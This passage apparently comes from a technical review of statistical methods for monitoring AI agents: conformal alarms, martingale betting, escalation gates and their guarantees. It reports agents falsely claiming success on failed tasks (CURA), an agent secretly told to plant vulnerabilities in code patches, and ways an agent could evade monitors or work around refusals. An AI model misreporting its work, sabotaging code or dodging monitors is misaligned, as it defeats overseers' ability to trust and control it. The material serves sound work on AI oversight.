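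1. Collect failed runs in which a person has marked the decisive error.
2. Have a language model score each step for how likely it is to be that error.
3. For each calibration run, add the scores from the first step up to and including the decisive error, and divide by the length of the run. This total is the nonconformity score.
4. Compute q from these totals, as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new failed run, keep the longest opening stretch whose total, divided by the run's length, is at most q.

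Suppose q is 0.28 and the first six steps of a ten-step run score 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first five scores add up to 2.5, or 0.25 after division by ten. The sixth raises this to 0.32, which is above q, so the method returns steps 1 to 5. These steps include the decisive error exactly when the total score up to and including that error, divided by ten, is at most q, so the usual ranking proof applies.

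Left filtering removes steps from the start instead, and two-way filtering keeps the overlap between the two stretches. All three versions need at least 1/α − 1 labelled failures.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 184 real failed runs labelled by people and on thousands of mathematics runs in which they had planted errors. Coverage met its targets when averaged over random splits of each dataset, but this gives little evidence about coverage on failures from a later month.

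On the real runs, right filtering with an 80% target removed only about 31% of the steps, so a person debugging a 50-step run would still have about 34 to read. The other filters removed less, because the errors in this dataset tend to come early.

The share of steps that right filtering removes seems to depend more on where errors occur than on the quality of the scorer. On one dataset with early errors, it removed 64% of steps using a scorer barely better than random guessing and 65% using a much better one, apparently because the method had learned mostly that errors come early. On datasets with late errors, it removed only 10% to 21% of steps.

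The paper also used the stretches to decide how far to roll back a failed agent before it tries again. A stretch from right filtering always starts at step 1, so rolling back to its start would mean starting over. These tests therefore used left filtering. The agent then succeeded in 77%, 68% and 75% of runs with early, middle and late errors. Restarting from the single most suspicious step gave 76%, 67% and 71%, and the differences were within one standard deviation.

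Labelling failures takes a lot of work. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reduces the need for labels by building its step scores from failed runs in which nobody has marked the error. It then picks the single step with the highest score, although some runs fail because of several errors together. The team could use such scores with the filtering method but would still need some labelled runs to calibrate q.

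### New agent versions

Runs from before and after a model update are not exchangeable, even if the team defines its run score carefully. The cleanest response is to discard the old runs and recalibrate on audited runs of the new version. With fewer than nine of these new runs, the 90% interval covers the full range of possible scores.

Adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after misses, avoids restarting calibration. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applied it to hourly quality scores for 50 agents. After a new release of the coding tool Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to near their old width over 48 hours. Ordinary split conformal intervals kept a fixed width, and their coverage dropped. In stable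 periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider.

This is weak evidence for risk scoring. The quality score combines benchmark results, downloads, online sentiment and signs of an active developer community, so the intervals predict an agent's public standing rather than the harm in any run. New scores also arrive every hour, while the team waits days for an audit. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the adaptive guarantee after 100 audited runs allows the miss rate to be up to 19 percentage points off target. A vendor could release another version before the team has audited 100 runs.

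Some agents' scores were also much harder to forecast than others'. Gao and colleagues report 64.6% coverage for the 15 most volatile agents, against a target of 80%, and 80.4% when they calibrated those agents separately. The 64.6% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports about 80% coverage for the other 35 agents and 80.4% for all 50. Coverage of 64.6% for 15 agents and about 80% for 35 would average about 75%.

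### Changing tasks

A change of tasks can break run calibration even if the agent stays the same. Li applied traffic classifiers calibrated on one of two datasets to the other. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, the prediction sets missed the true label every time, although one model's top guess was right 78% of the time. The models were so confident on familiar traffic that calibration set a very strict threshold, and almost no label met it on unfamiliar traffic.

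At least 96% of the sets in these tests were empty, and a team can see this warning sign without an audit. Severity intervals have no such sign, because a score plus or minus a fixed margin is never empty. The coding team would have to compare the tasks instead, for instance by checking whether this month's runs use the same languages and tools as the calibration runs.

Repeated tasks cause a different problem. If the agent tries the same difficult ticket five times, those runs probably resemble each other more than they resemble runs on other tickets. The team can keep one random run per ticket, and n is then the number of tickets.

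### Interventions that change the rest of a run

If the team only accepts or holds finished runs, its threshold doesn't affect what happens inside them, so the team can calculate the loss at every threshold from the same log. If the team intervenes during a run, the threshold affects the rest of the run, and the log no longer shows what would happen at another threshold.

The guarantee can still hold if every intervention permanently ends the run. Suppose the monitor updates the combined score before each action and stops the run once it exceeds λ. The combined score never falls as steps are added, so a lower λ stops the run at the same point or earlier. The steps before that point are the same as in the log. If the loss is the severity accumulated before the stop, lowering λ never increases it, so conformal risk control applies.

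This argument fails if an action is refused and the agent continues. *ToolChain-CRC* assumes that the loss is monotone for the same underlying run, but here each threshold produces a different run. A stricter threshold could cause more harm if the agent gets around a refusal in a more damaging way.

The team could instead assign runs at random to a few thresholds and audit each group with its monitor on. Each threshold needs its own calibration runs, and the team has to correct for choosing among the thresholds after seeing the results. The calibration also goes out of date if the agent learns from earlier refusals, because the same threshold then produces different runs.

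## Alarms that are checked after every action

A monitor that can interrupt the coding agent has to decide after every action whether to raise an alarm. Suppose each check in a harmless run has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39% in 50 actions (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% in 200.

Dependence between the checks changes these figures, but the average number of false alarms in 50 actions remains 0.5. If the runs that have false alarms average five each, only 10% of runs have any. That share is 1% if all 50 checks always raise false alarms together, and 50% if no run ever has more than one. An agent's errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably below 39%, but the 1% rate per check isn't enough to work out how far below.

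The team could apply the Bonferroni correction to the checks, but would need to know the maximum run length in advance. Two other methods directly limit the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a run.

### Calibrating on the highest value in each run

An alarm usually compares a running statistic, such as the latest risk score or a cumulative total, with a threshold. A harmless run has a false alarm exactly when the statistic's highest value crosses the threshold, so the team needs only that value from each past run.

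*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer. For the coding team, the method would work as follows.

1. Collect past runs that the audit found harmless, and compute the statistic after every action.
2. Record the highest value in each run.
3. Sort these maxima and choose one near the top as the threshold.

With 99 harmless runs and a 10% limit, the usual ranking argument sets the threshold at the 90th smallest maximum. This limits false alarms to 10% on average over calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues choose a higher threshold, so that the team's own calibration set meets the limit with a chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum, which four of the 99 runs exceed. At that confidence, the method needs at least 29 harmless runs for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

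As in other run-level calibration, the actions within a run can depend on each other, but the harmless runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as new harmless runs. The team has many more harmless runs than harmful ones. It can calibrate on runs recorded without the alarm, because the alarm doesn't affect a run until it first goes off.

The choice of statistic determines how many bad runs the alarm catches. *E-valuator* uses scores from a verifier, a model that predicts after each step whether the agent will succeed. The statistic is the probability of the scores so far in failed runs divided by their probability in successful runs. These probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio with a separate logistic regression for each step.

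On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, this method caught 78% of failed runs with the false-alarm limit set at 40%, and it raised false alarms in 31% of successful runs. The verifier's latest score, calibrated on maxima in the same way, caught only 36% of failed runs. Without that calibration, stopping whenever the verifier's estimated chance of success fell below 40% caught 84% but raised false alarms in 60% of successful runs. Most teams would not accept a false-alarm limit anywhere near 40%, so these figures mainly show the value of a good statistic.

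### Betting against normality

The second method treats monitoring as a series of bets that the agent is behaving abnormally. It first gives each new score a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high. If the new score is the third highest of 100, its p-value is about 0.03.

When the observations are exchangeable, a small random adjustment makes these p-values independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024) attributes the method's validity to this property.

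The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each action by a payoff that depends on the p-value. The payoff must average 1 over uniform p-values. *WATCH* (2025), which describes this kind of monitoring for deployed AI models, uses the payoff

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

A negative ε is a bet on small p-values. With ε = −1.5, the capital could develop as follows.

| Action | p-value | Payoff | Capital |
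|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.69 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.72 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.66 | 6.21 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 1.72 | 10.69 |

For a 10% limit on false alarms, the monitor raises the alarm when the capital reaches 1/0.1 = 10, which happens at action 7. A 1% limit requires a capital of 100, which would take five more p-values of 0.02.

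The limit holds because the bets are fair. If each p-value is uniform given the earlier ones, every bet leaves the expected capital unchanged. The capital starts at 1 and never goes negative, so it is a test martingale. If the monitor stops betting as soon as its capital reaches 10, its expected capital is still at most 1. Runs that reach 10 contribute at least ten times their probability to this expectation, so their probability is at most 1/10.

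By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how long the run lasts or how often the team checks. The bound also holds for a supermartingale, whose expected value can fall but never rise.

The monitor can vary its bets according to earlier p-values, for example by betting more after several small ones, but it can't use the full history of the data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out that under exchangeability, any martingale based on the full history is constant and so can't accumulate evidence. A monitor that reads the agent's transcript before choosing its next bet therefore loses the guarantee.

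### When actions in a run depend on each other

Ville's inequality can fail if each p-value is uniform by itself but depends on the earlier ones. Suppose one harmless run in ten takes place in an unfamiliar codebase, where p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. In the other nine, they are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1. Across all harmless runs, each p-value is then uniform. But in the unfamiliar codebase every payoff is at least 1.6, so the capital passes 100 within ten actions (1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110). At least 10% of harmless runs raise a false alarm, although the stated limit is 1%.

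A test of exchangeability is also unsuitable here because even a harmless run isn't exchangeable. Given enough actions, the monitor could detect this and raise a false alarm.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, examined this premise for a monitor that decides when to update a forecasting system. On exchangeable synthetic data, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They argue that the premise is hardest to meet when the data are dependent and when the monitor changes the system whose scores it reads. An agent monitor can face both problems. Han and Qu recommend testing such methods on data with nothing to detect.

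*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) emphasizes that Ville's inequality holds for any nonnegative supermartingale that starts at an expected value of at most 1. Exchangeability is therefore not essential, but without it something else must ensure that the expected capital, given the past, never rises.

The ratio in *E-valuator* would be a test martingale if its probabilities were exact, and the threshold 1/α would then need no calibration. With estimated probabilities, a variant of this threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on a mathematics dataset and, slightly, on HotpotQA (41% false alarms at a limit of 40%).

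The team can still use the capital as its running statistic if it sets the threshold from the highest capital reached in each past harmless run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that this replaces the exact guarantee with one that holds with high probability over the calibration sample, but the alarm can be less conservative and catch more failures. The team could also use the betting method to compare runs, with one p-value per run. The method's premise then holds as long as the runs are exchangeable, so a large capital is evidence of drift, though it comes too late to stop a run in progress.

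### The alarm in ToolChain-CRC

*ToolChain-CRC* adds an alarm to its rule for accepting finished runs. After each step, it multiplies the capital by

exp(η(R − α) − ψ),

where R is the risk of the step, α is the target risk and η is the size of the bet. The charge ψ must be large enough that the factor averages at most 1 during acceptable operation, given everything that happened earlier. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 1/δ, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm to δ.

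The paper assumes the condition on the average instead of deriving it from the calibration runs. The condition holds if the expected risk of every step, given the history, is at most α. For risks between 0 and 1, a charge of η²/8 is then enough. But after the coding agent misreads a file, the expected risk of its next few actions can be well above α, even if its average risk is far below α.

Take α = 0.08, η = 1 and δ = 0.05. A failed step multiplies the capital by about 2.2 and a clean step by about 0.81, so four failures at the start raise it above 20 and trigger the alarm. Suppose each run has 50 actions, one run in ten starts with four failures, and no other actions fail. Only 0.8% of actions fail, a tenth of the target, but the alarm goes off in 10% of runs, twice the stated limit. A team may find those alarms useful, but it can't use δ to predict how often they will occur.

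A long quiet period makes the alarm slower to respond to later failures. After 40 clean steps, the capital has fallen to about 0.0003, and it takes 15 failures in a row to trigger the alarm. Changing η during the run could reduce this delay if each value is set before the next step is observed.

The alarm also needs the value of R immediately, so the team would have to replace the audit result with the risk score or an automatic check. The limit would then apply to that substitute. The paper's experiments don't test the alarm separately.

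### Anytime-valid conformal risk control

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) uses "anytime" in a different sense. The method is for a team that recalibrates whenever a new audit arrives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new case stays at or below α for every size of the calibration set.

The method chooses the smallest threshold at which the average calibration loss is at most α minus a correction. For a 10% target miss rate and 1,000 calibration cases, the paper's formulas give the following limits, the last two of which hold with 90% confidence.

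| Guarantee | Highest allowed miss rate in calibration |
|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 9.9% |
| For this calibration set, at one fixed size | 7.6% |
| For this calibration set, at every size | 6.6% |

The strictest version returns the full range until the team has 53 cases. Hultberg and colleagues prove that no correction of this kind can shrink faster than √(log log n/n), where n is the number of cases. If it did, the true miss rate would almost surely exceed the target at infinitely many values of n.

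The proof uses Ville's inequality and meets its required condition by assuming that all calibration and test cases are independent draws from one distribution. The actions in one run don't satisfy this assumption. An extension handles changes in the distribution, but only if the team knows how much more or less likely each case has become. Hultberg and colleagues leave time series to future work.

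Even with independent actions, the method wouldn't solve the problem of repeated checks. It could keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per action after every recalibration, but a 50-action run would still have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. The method is more useful for updating a threshold for whole runs as audits arrive, provided that the runs are independent and alike.

### CURA: testing alarms on computer-use agents

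*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested an alarm on an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, solving 290 and failing 71. It ended 64 of the failed tasks by claiming success, reached the 100-step limit in six, and was stopped by a provider's content filter in one. In about 9,100 model calls, it never used its tool for declaring failure.

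The agent's instructions may partly explain this. They reserved that tool for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check of whether the task was possible. The check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the check. A smaller agent from a different developer declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, but more than half of its success claims were false.

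CURA monitors six signals at each step, including the number of tokens the agent writes, phrases such as "not working", and how much the screen differs from earlier ones. It standardizes the signals and adds them up, with signs chosen so that a higher total S means more risk. A cumulative-sum statistic, or CUSUM, then collects the evidence:

W_new = max(0, W_old + S − 0.5).

If W is 0 and the next four values of S are −1, 0.3, 2 and 3, W becomes 0, 0, 1.5 and 4. Because W never falls below zero, a long quiet period can't cancel later signs of trouble the way it does in the *ToolChain-CRC* example.

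A procedure called Learn-then-Test sets the alarm threshold using successful runs that were not used to fit the signals. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each threshold, an exact binomial test checks whether the data rule out a false-alarm rate above the limit. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails this test and uses the previous one.

Lowering the threshold can only add false alarms. The procedure therefore makes a mistake only if the first threshold that is too low passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. With 99 successful runs and a 10% limit, a threshold passes if at most four runs raise an alarm. This matches the rule based on run maxima, because a run raises an alarm exactly when its highest W reaches the threshold.

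| False-alarm limit | Realised false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median steps before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the 10% limit, the alarm went off in 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones. Some of the successful runs had helped set the threshold, so Kumar and colleagues also split the successful runs at random 200 times into groups for fitting, calibration and testing. On the test runs, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% and exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, consistent with the 5% allowance. The alarm caught 41% of failures on average.

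Much of this performance may come from failed runs tending to be longer. An alarm that goes off at step 40 in every run that gets that far caught 34% of failures at a similar false-alarm rate, about five fewer of the 71 than CURA caught on the random splits. A CUSUM based only on tokens also caught 34%. At the 5% limit, CURA did no better than the token alarm.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting martingale instead of the CUSUM. Its false-alarm rate was 9.7% at a 10% limit, and it raised alarms earlier than the CUSUM but caught fewer failures. They give no argument that its p-values are valid given the past, so this result is evidence for the limit only on the tasks they tested.

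### Recovering failed runs

Kumar and colleagues also reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with the alarm set to the 20% limit. When the alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the recent steps and either corrected the agent or made it plan again, at most twice per task. The alarm went off in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. When the stronger model instead planned every failed task from the start, 23 also succeeded, but only 17 tasks succeeded with both methods.

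Some of the rescued tasks would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Kumar and colleagues consider 13 changes of outcome in each group consistent with ordinary variation between reruns. They also didn't test interventions at random moments, so the experiment can't show how much the timing of the alarm contributed.

The same threshold also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 successful runs, and eight of those tasks failed when the researchers reran them with the supervisor available. The net gain was therefore 15 tasks, which raised the share solved from 80.3% to 84.5%.

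### What CURA misses

CURA worked best on failed runs that were long and unproductive. At the 10% limit, it caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the document editor and media player. The missed runs typically ended quickly with a confident but false claim of success. In one document-editing task, the agent carried out a mistaken plan but showed no unusual behaviour that the monitor could detect.

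Several other ideas gave null results. When scoring whole runs after they had finished, CURA ranked a failed run above a successful one 82.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for total token count, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). The agent's token probabilities predicted failure no better than run length did. A language model that judged single screenshots performed at chance, and no signal reliably showed whether a better plan could rescue a failed run. On the smaller agent, adding the visual signal made predictions worse than using run length alone.

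Kumar and colleagues state that their guarantee bounds only false alarms. An alarm that never went off would satisfy it, so it doesn't ensure that the alarm catches failures or that a run without an alarm is correct or safe. They also make no claim about agents that try to evade the monitor, for example by keeping runs short and avoiding telltale phrases, and they advise not to train an agent against the monitor.

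Even the limit on false alarms holds only while new successful runs resemble those used for calibration. With the same threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled on runs planned by the stronger model.

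## Using calibrated intervals to decide when to escalate

CURA's alarm is meant to detect runs that have gone wrong, but the coding team must also decide whether to allow each action. The team can base this decision on an interval, a prediction set or a calibrated threshold. None of the usual rules directly limits the share of allowed actions that turn out harmful, which is probably what the team cares about most.

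### Four escalation rules

The simplest rule escalates an action when the upper end of its interval passes a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.6 and the margin is 0.20, as before. The command that deletes a build directory has the interval [0.10, 0.50], so the team allows it. An action with a score of 0.45 has an interval that ends at 0.65, so the team escalates it.

If an allowed action turns out to have a severity above 0.6, that severity is above its interval, so the interval doesn't contain it. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of all actions can therefore be both allowed and more severe than 0.6. Severities below the interval don't matter here, so the team can rank the signed errors y − f(x) instead of the absolute ones, which never makes the upper margin larger.

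With a fixed margin, the rule is just a score threshold of 0.40. A varying margin lets the team treat actions with the same score differently. For example, a deployment script and a file read may both score 0.30, but with margins of 0.40 and 0.05 respectively, the team would escalate only the script.

Another rule, from KnowNo (Ren and colleagues, 2023), escalates when a prediction set has more than one member. KnowNo is a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists possible next steps, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones. The robot acts if exactly one step remains and otherwise asks a person. The set contains the right step with probability at least 1 − α, so the probability that the robot takes a wrong step without asking is at most α. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts KnowNo among the methods that guarantee safety but may need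 frequent human help.

KnowNo's sets measure uncertainty about what the user wants, not about danger. If a user asks the coding agent to "clean up the branch", the agent would ask a question when the set contains two harmless readings, but would proceed when it contains only a dangerous one. To apply the idea to risk, the team can build sets from the labels "harmless" and "harmful" and allow an action only if its set is exactly {harmless}. Checking that the set has one member isn't enough, because {harmful} also has one. If the sets are calibrated separately on harmful cases, this rule allows at most a fraction α of harmful actions.

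The team can also set a score threshold with conformal risk control, which bounds the average loss from allowed actions, or move the threshold after each observed loss. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the theory behind moving thresholds, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024 as conformal decision theory. The update resembles adaptive conformal inference but acts on decisions instead of intervals:

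λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(lossₜ − α).

Here λ measures caution. Suppose the team holds every action with a score of at least 1 − λ, so it holds everything when λ = 1. With η = 0.05 and a 1% target, one harmful action raises λ by 0.0495, and 99 harmless ones lower it by the same amount. If λ starts at 0.5, the average loss over T actions is at most 1% + 11/T, which is 2.1% after 1,000 actions. The bound applies to any sequence of actions, provided that a high enough λ always brings the loss to zero.

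This rule keeps relaxing until something goes wrong. After 1,000 harmless actions, λ has fallen from 0.5 to 0, and the team holds only actions with a score of 1. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

| The team escalates when | What stays below α | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| the upper bound passes a limit | share of all actions that are allowed and above the limit | exchangeable actions |
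| the set is not exactly {harmless} | share of harmful actions that are allowed | exchangeable harmful actions |
| the score passes a risk-controlled threshold | average loss per action | exchangeable actions and a loss that never rises with caution |
| the score passes a moving threshold | long-run average loss, apart from a shrinking term | an observed loss for every action |

### Coverage after selection

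An interval that covers 90% of all actions can cover a much smaller share of the allowed ones, for example when the team sets a strict limit and allows only 200 of 1,000 actions.

| | Actions | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| Escalated | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

An action can have a low score because it is harmless or because its risk was underestimated. When the team selects low-scoring actions, it also selects underestimated ones, whose true risk can be above the interval's upper bound.

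The miss rate among allowed actions can be as high as α divided by the share of actions allowed. For α = 0.1, this limit is 50% if the team allows 20% of actions and 10.5% if it allows 95%. Conformal risk control has the same problem, because it limits harm as a share of all actions, as it did for whole runs.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that prediction sets can have valid coverage for any policy fixed in advance, such as an escalation rule, but that using the sets to select the policy nullifies the guarantee. The selection makes the new actions depend on the calibration data in a way that the proof doesn't allow for.

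### Guarantees for the allowed actions alone

If the team fixes its score threshold in advance, it can recalibrate on the actions below that threshold. Suppose 80 of 99 new audited actions score below 0.40. The team takes the 73rd smallest of their 80 errors as the margin, and the resulting intervals cover at least 90% of future actions that score below 0.40. The usual ranking argument applies because the same fixed threshold selects both old and new actions. However, if the new margin is 0.35, an allowed action with a score of 0.30 has an upper bound of 0.65. If the team escalates that action because its upper bound exceeds 0.6, it changes the selection again and loses the guarantee.

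Limiting the harmful share of allowed actions is harder because a stricter threshold can raise that share. Suppose a threshold of 0.4 allows 500 actions, of which 5 are harmful, and a threshold of 0.1 allows 100, of which 3 are harmful. The stricter threshold allows fewer harmful actions, but they make up 3% of what it allows instead of 1%. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter, so it can't control this share.

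Prinster and colleagues extend the method to such losses. The team would treat each run as one case and define its loss as the harmful share of its allowed actions. It would start with a rule that holds every action, relax the rule step by step, and stop before the adjusted average loss first exceeds the target. Standard risk control may instead choose a lenient threshold that happens to look safe. The extended guarantee requires the losses to change smoothly with the threshold and the chosen threshold to be stable when one case is replaced. In a medical question-answering experiment, the method controlled a similar quantity, the share of false claims among those kept in an answer.

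A more basic approach is to audit a random sample of allowed actions and compute a binomial confidence limit. If 299 independent audits find no harm, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of allowed actions are harmful. With one harmful case in the sample, the same conclusion requires 473 audits. The team has to fix its threshold before drawing the sample or correct for having tried several thresholds.

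### Risk-controlled thresholds in practice

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian scores each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, given the user's goal and the current screen. The action executes if its score is below the calibrated threshold. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user or make the agent reconsider.

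Feng and colleagues' formula bounds the harmful actions executed as a share of all proposed steps, although they describe a 1% budget as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. On a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign tasks, with each half weighted equally, harmful executed actions made up 2.19% of proposed steps. CORA executed 89.7% of the steps, so 2.44% of the executed steps were harmful. The two percentages are close only because CORA executed most steps.

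On the harmful tasks alone, CORA executed 79.8% of steps, and 4.37% of all steps were both harmful and executed. The paper calls the execution rate a "goal achievement rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent finished its task. For three of the seven comparison systems, the reported share of executed steps that were harmful is lower than the share of all steps that were both harmful and executed. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, so comparisons with those three systems need caution.

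The calibration unit is a single step. Feng and colleagues keep all steps of an episode in the same data split, which prevents near-copies from leaking into the test set. This doesn't make the steps within an episode exchangeable, so 1,075 steps from a limited number of episodes may carry much less information than 1,075 independent cases. The benchmark tasks were also written independently of the calibration data, so the theorem doesn't cover the result on those tasks, though it is evidence of how CORA handles a shift.

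One of CORA's ablations shows that a later stage can undo the guarantee. With a 5% budget, the threshold alone let through harmful actions in 2.42% of steps and executed 89.95% of steps. Letting the Diagnostician decide whether to release rejected actions raised these figures to 5.67% and 93.30%. If both results describe the same 1,075 steps, 35 of the 36 actions the Diagnostician released were harmful. The team should therefore calibrate its whole procedure, including anything that can release a held action.

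On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA detected 76% of risky cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones, so a reviewer would see many false alarms at that setting.

The same control works on larger and cleaner data in *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a method for deciding which chest X-ray findings a system may report without review. Five image classifiers estimate the probability of each of 14 findings. A small model then estimates the chance of an error from the classifiers' predictions, their disagreement and how unusual the image looks. Each finding has its own threshold, calibrated so that at most 5% of all cases are both accepted and wrong. The calibration unit is one image for one finding, and all images of a patient stay in the same split.

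The router accepted 91.3% of cases on average. Accepted errors averaged 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.2% when the system accepted everything. Thirteen of the 14 findings met their target, but pneumothorax missed it at 5.9%. With about 28,000 test images and 14,000 for calibration, the pneumothorax rate would be roughly four standard deviations above the target if all images were independent. Repeated images of the same patients make chance a more plausible explanation, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

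A separate 5% error budget for each finding doesn't limit errors per patient to 5%. Adding up the 14 rates gives about 0.55 accepted errors per image. Errors would add up the same way for the coding team if it gave file edits, shell commands and network requests separate budgets in every run. Four findings also had error rates below 5% before routing, so the router accepted nearly all of those cases. The error rate for hernias was 1.1%, so a 5% target doesn't constrain the router.

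Li and colleagues also attached the router to MedRAX, an agent that uses a language model to read X-rays. On a second dataset, accepted errors fell from 20.9% to 4.6%, and the agent accepted slightly more cases. But only 9 of 12 findings met the 5% target. On a subsample of the first dataset, 7 of 14 findings met it when the router used MedRAX's own classifier.

### Learning from each review

In both systems, a reviewer's answer settles only the case under review. Zhang and colleagues designed their method, CARE, to learn from each answer and need fewer reviews later. It treats every case as a yes-or-no question and works as follows.

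1. A statistical model learns where human answers differ from the AI's and corrects the AI's prediction and confidence for similar cases.
2. If the corrected confidence is above a calibrated threshold, CARE accepts the prediction. Otherwise a human decides.
3. CARE also sends some cases to a human at random, with probabilities that depend on how much it expects to learn.

Each update changes the model, so old calibration errors would soon be out of date. CARE therefore keeps several versions of the model, each fitted without one group of labelled cases, and checks each version on the group left out. It weights these checks to correct for how it chose which cases to label. The calibration unit is one labelled case.

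At any fixed time, the probability that the final decision is wrong stays below the chosen tolerance. On a dataset of workplace hazards, with a tolerance of 5%, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to a human, compared with 57.1% for a method that calibrated the AI's original confidence. Across four datasets covering language, images, driving and video, CARE reduced human queries by 25% to 81% relative to the baselines.

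The proof assumes that cases are independent draws from one distribution and that humans always answer correctly, so every reviewed case counts as zero error. If humans decide 21.7% of cases, a 5% overall error rate would mean about 6.4% among the automatic decisions. The coding team could use CARE to classify finished, unrelated runs, but the successive actions of one run aren't independent.

### A penalty that moves with losses

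Overman and Bayati use conformal decision theory to choose between several proposed actions. Each candidate has a utility, which the main agent assigns, and scores from a group of weaker overseers. A designated safe action, such as doing nothing, serves as the baseline. The penalty Δ for a candidate is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between their scores for the candidate and for the baseline. The system picks the candidate with the highest value of

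utility − λΔ,

and moves λ after each observed loss. If a risky patch has a utility of 0.9 and a penalty of 2, and the baseline has a utility of 0.2, the system picks the patch as long as λ is below 0.35.

The experiment used 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half of the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was called ten times to score each patch, with four random files from the project as context. The calibration unit was one issue, and the system received immediate feedback on whether the chosen patch was vulnerable.

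Always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12.0% of issues with no vulnerabilities. Always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0%, with vulnerabilities in 55.0%. For comparison, the last column gives the share of issues that choosing randomly between these two policies would solve on average at the same vulnerability rate.

| Target | Vulnerable | Solved | Solved by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
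| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

The vulnerability rate followed its target closely, as the theory predicts. But using the overseers' scores solved only one to four more issues out of 300 than using the coin flip. The update can keep the average loss on target even when the overseers are nearly useless, because it falls back on the baseline often enough. So a loss rate that matches its target is weak evidence that the overseers can recognize a bad patch.

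The experiment on text-based adventure games looks better in this respect. With a 15% target, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps without a loss of reward. Each game step was one unit, and the violation labels came from separate calls to the model that played the game. At a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.2% after 100 steps, when the bound's shrinking term is still large.

Late audits add only a small term to the bound, as with a single conformal margin. The team would still need a loss for every allowed action, which its sparse audits don't provide.

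### Vaara: a gate that acts on the upper bound

Vaara is an open-source Python package that scores each tool call, then allows, escalates or denies it based on the upper end of a conformal interval. By default, it allows calls whose upper end is below 0.55, denies those above 0.85 and escalates those in between.

The package description gives an example of a first call to a money-transfer function on a fresh installation. The call scores 0.275 and gets the interval [0.085, 0.465], so Vaara allows it. The margin is 0.19 on each side, but there is no outcome history from which to compute it. Without that history, split conformal prediction would return the full range from 0 to 1. The upper end of that range is above the denial threshold of 0.85, so a gate with a valid interval would deny every first call.

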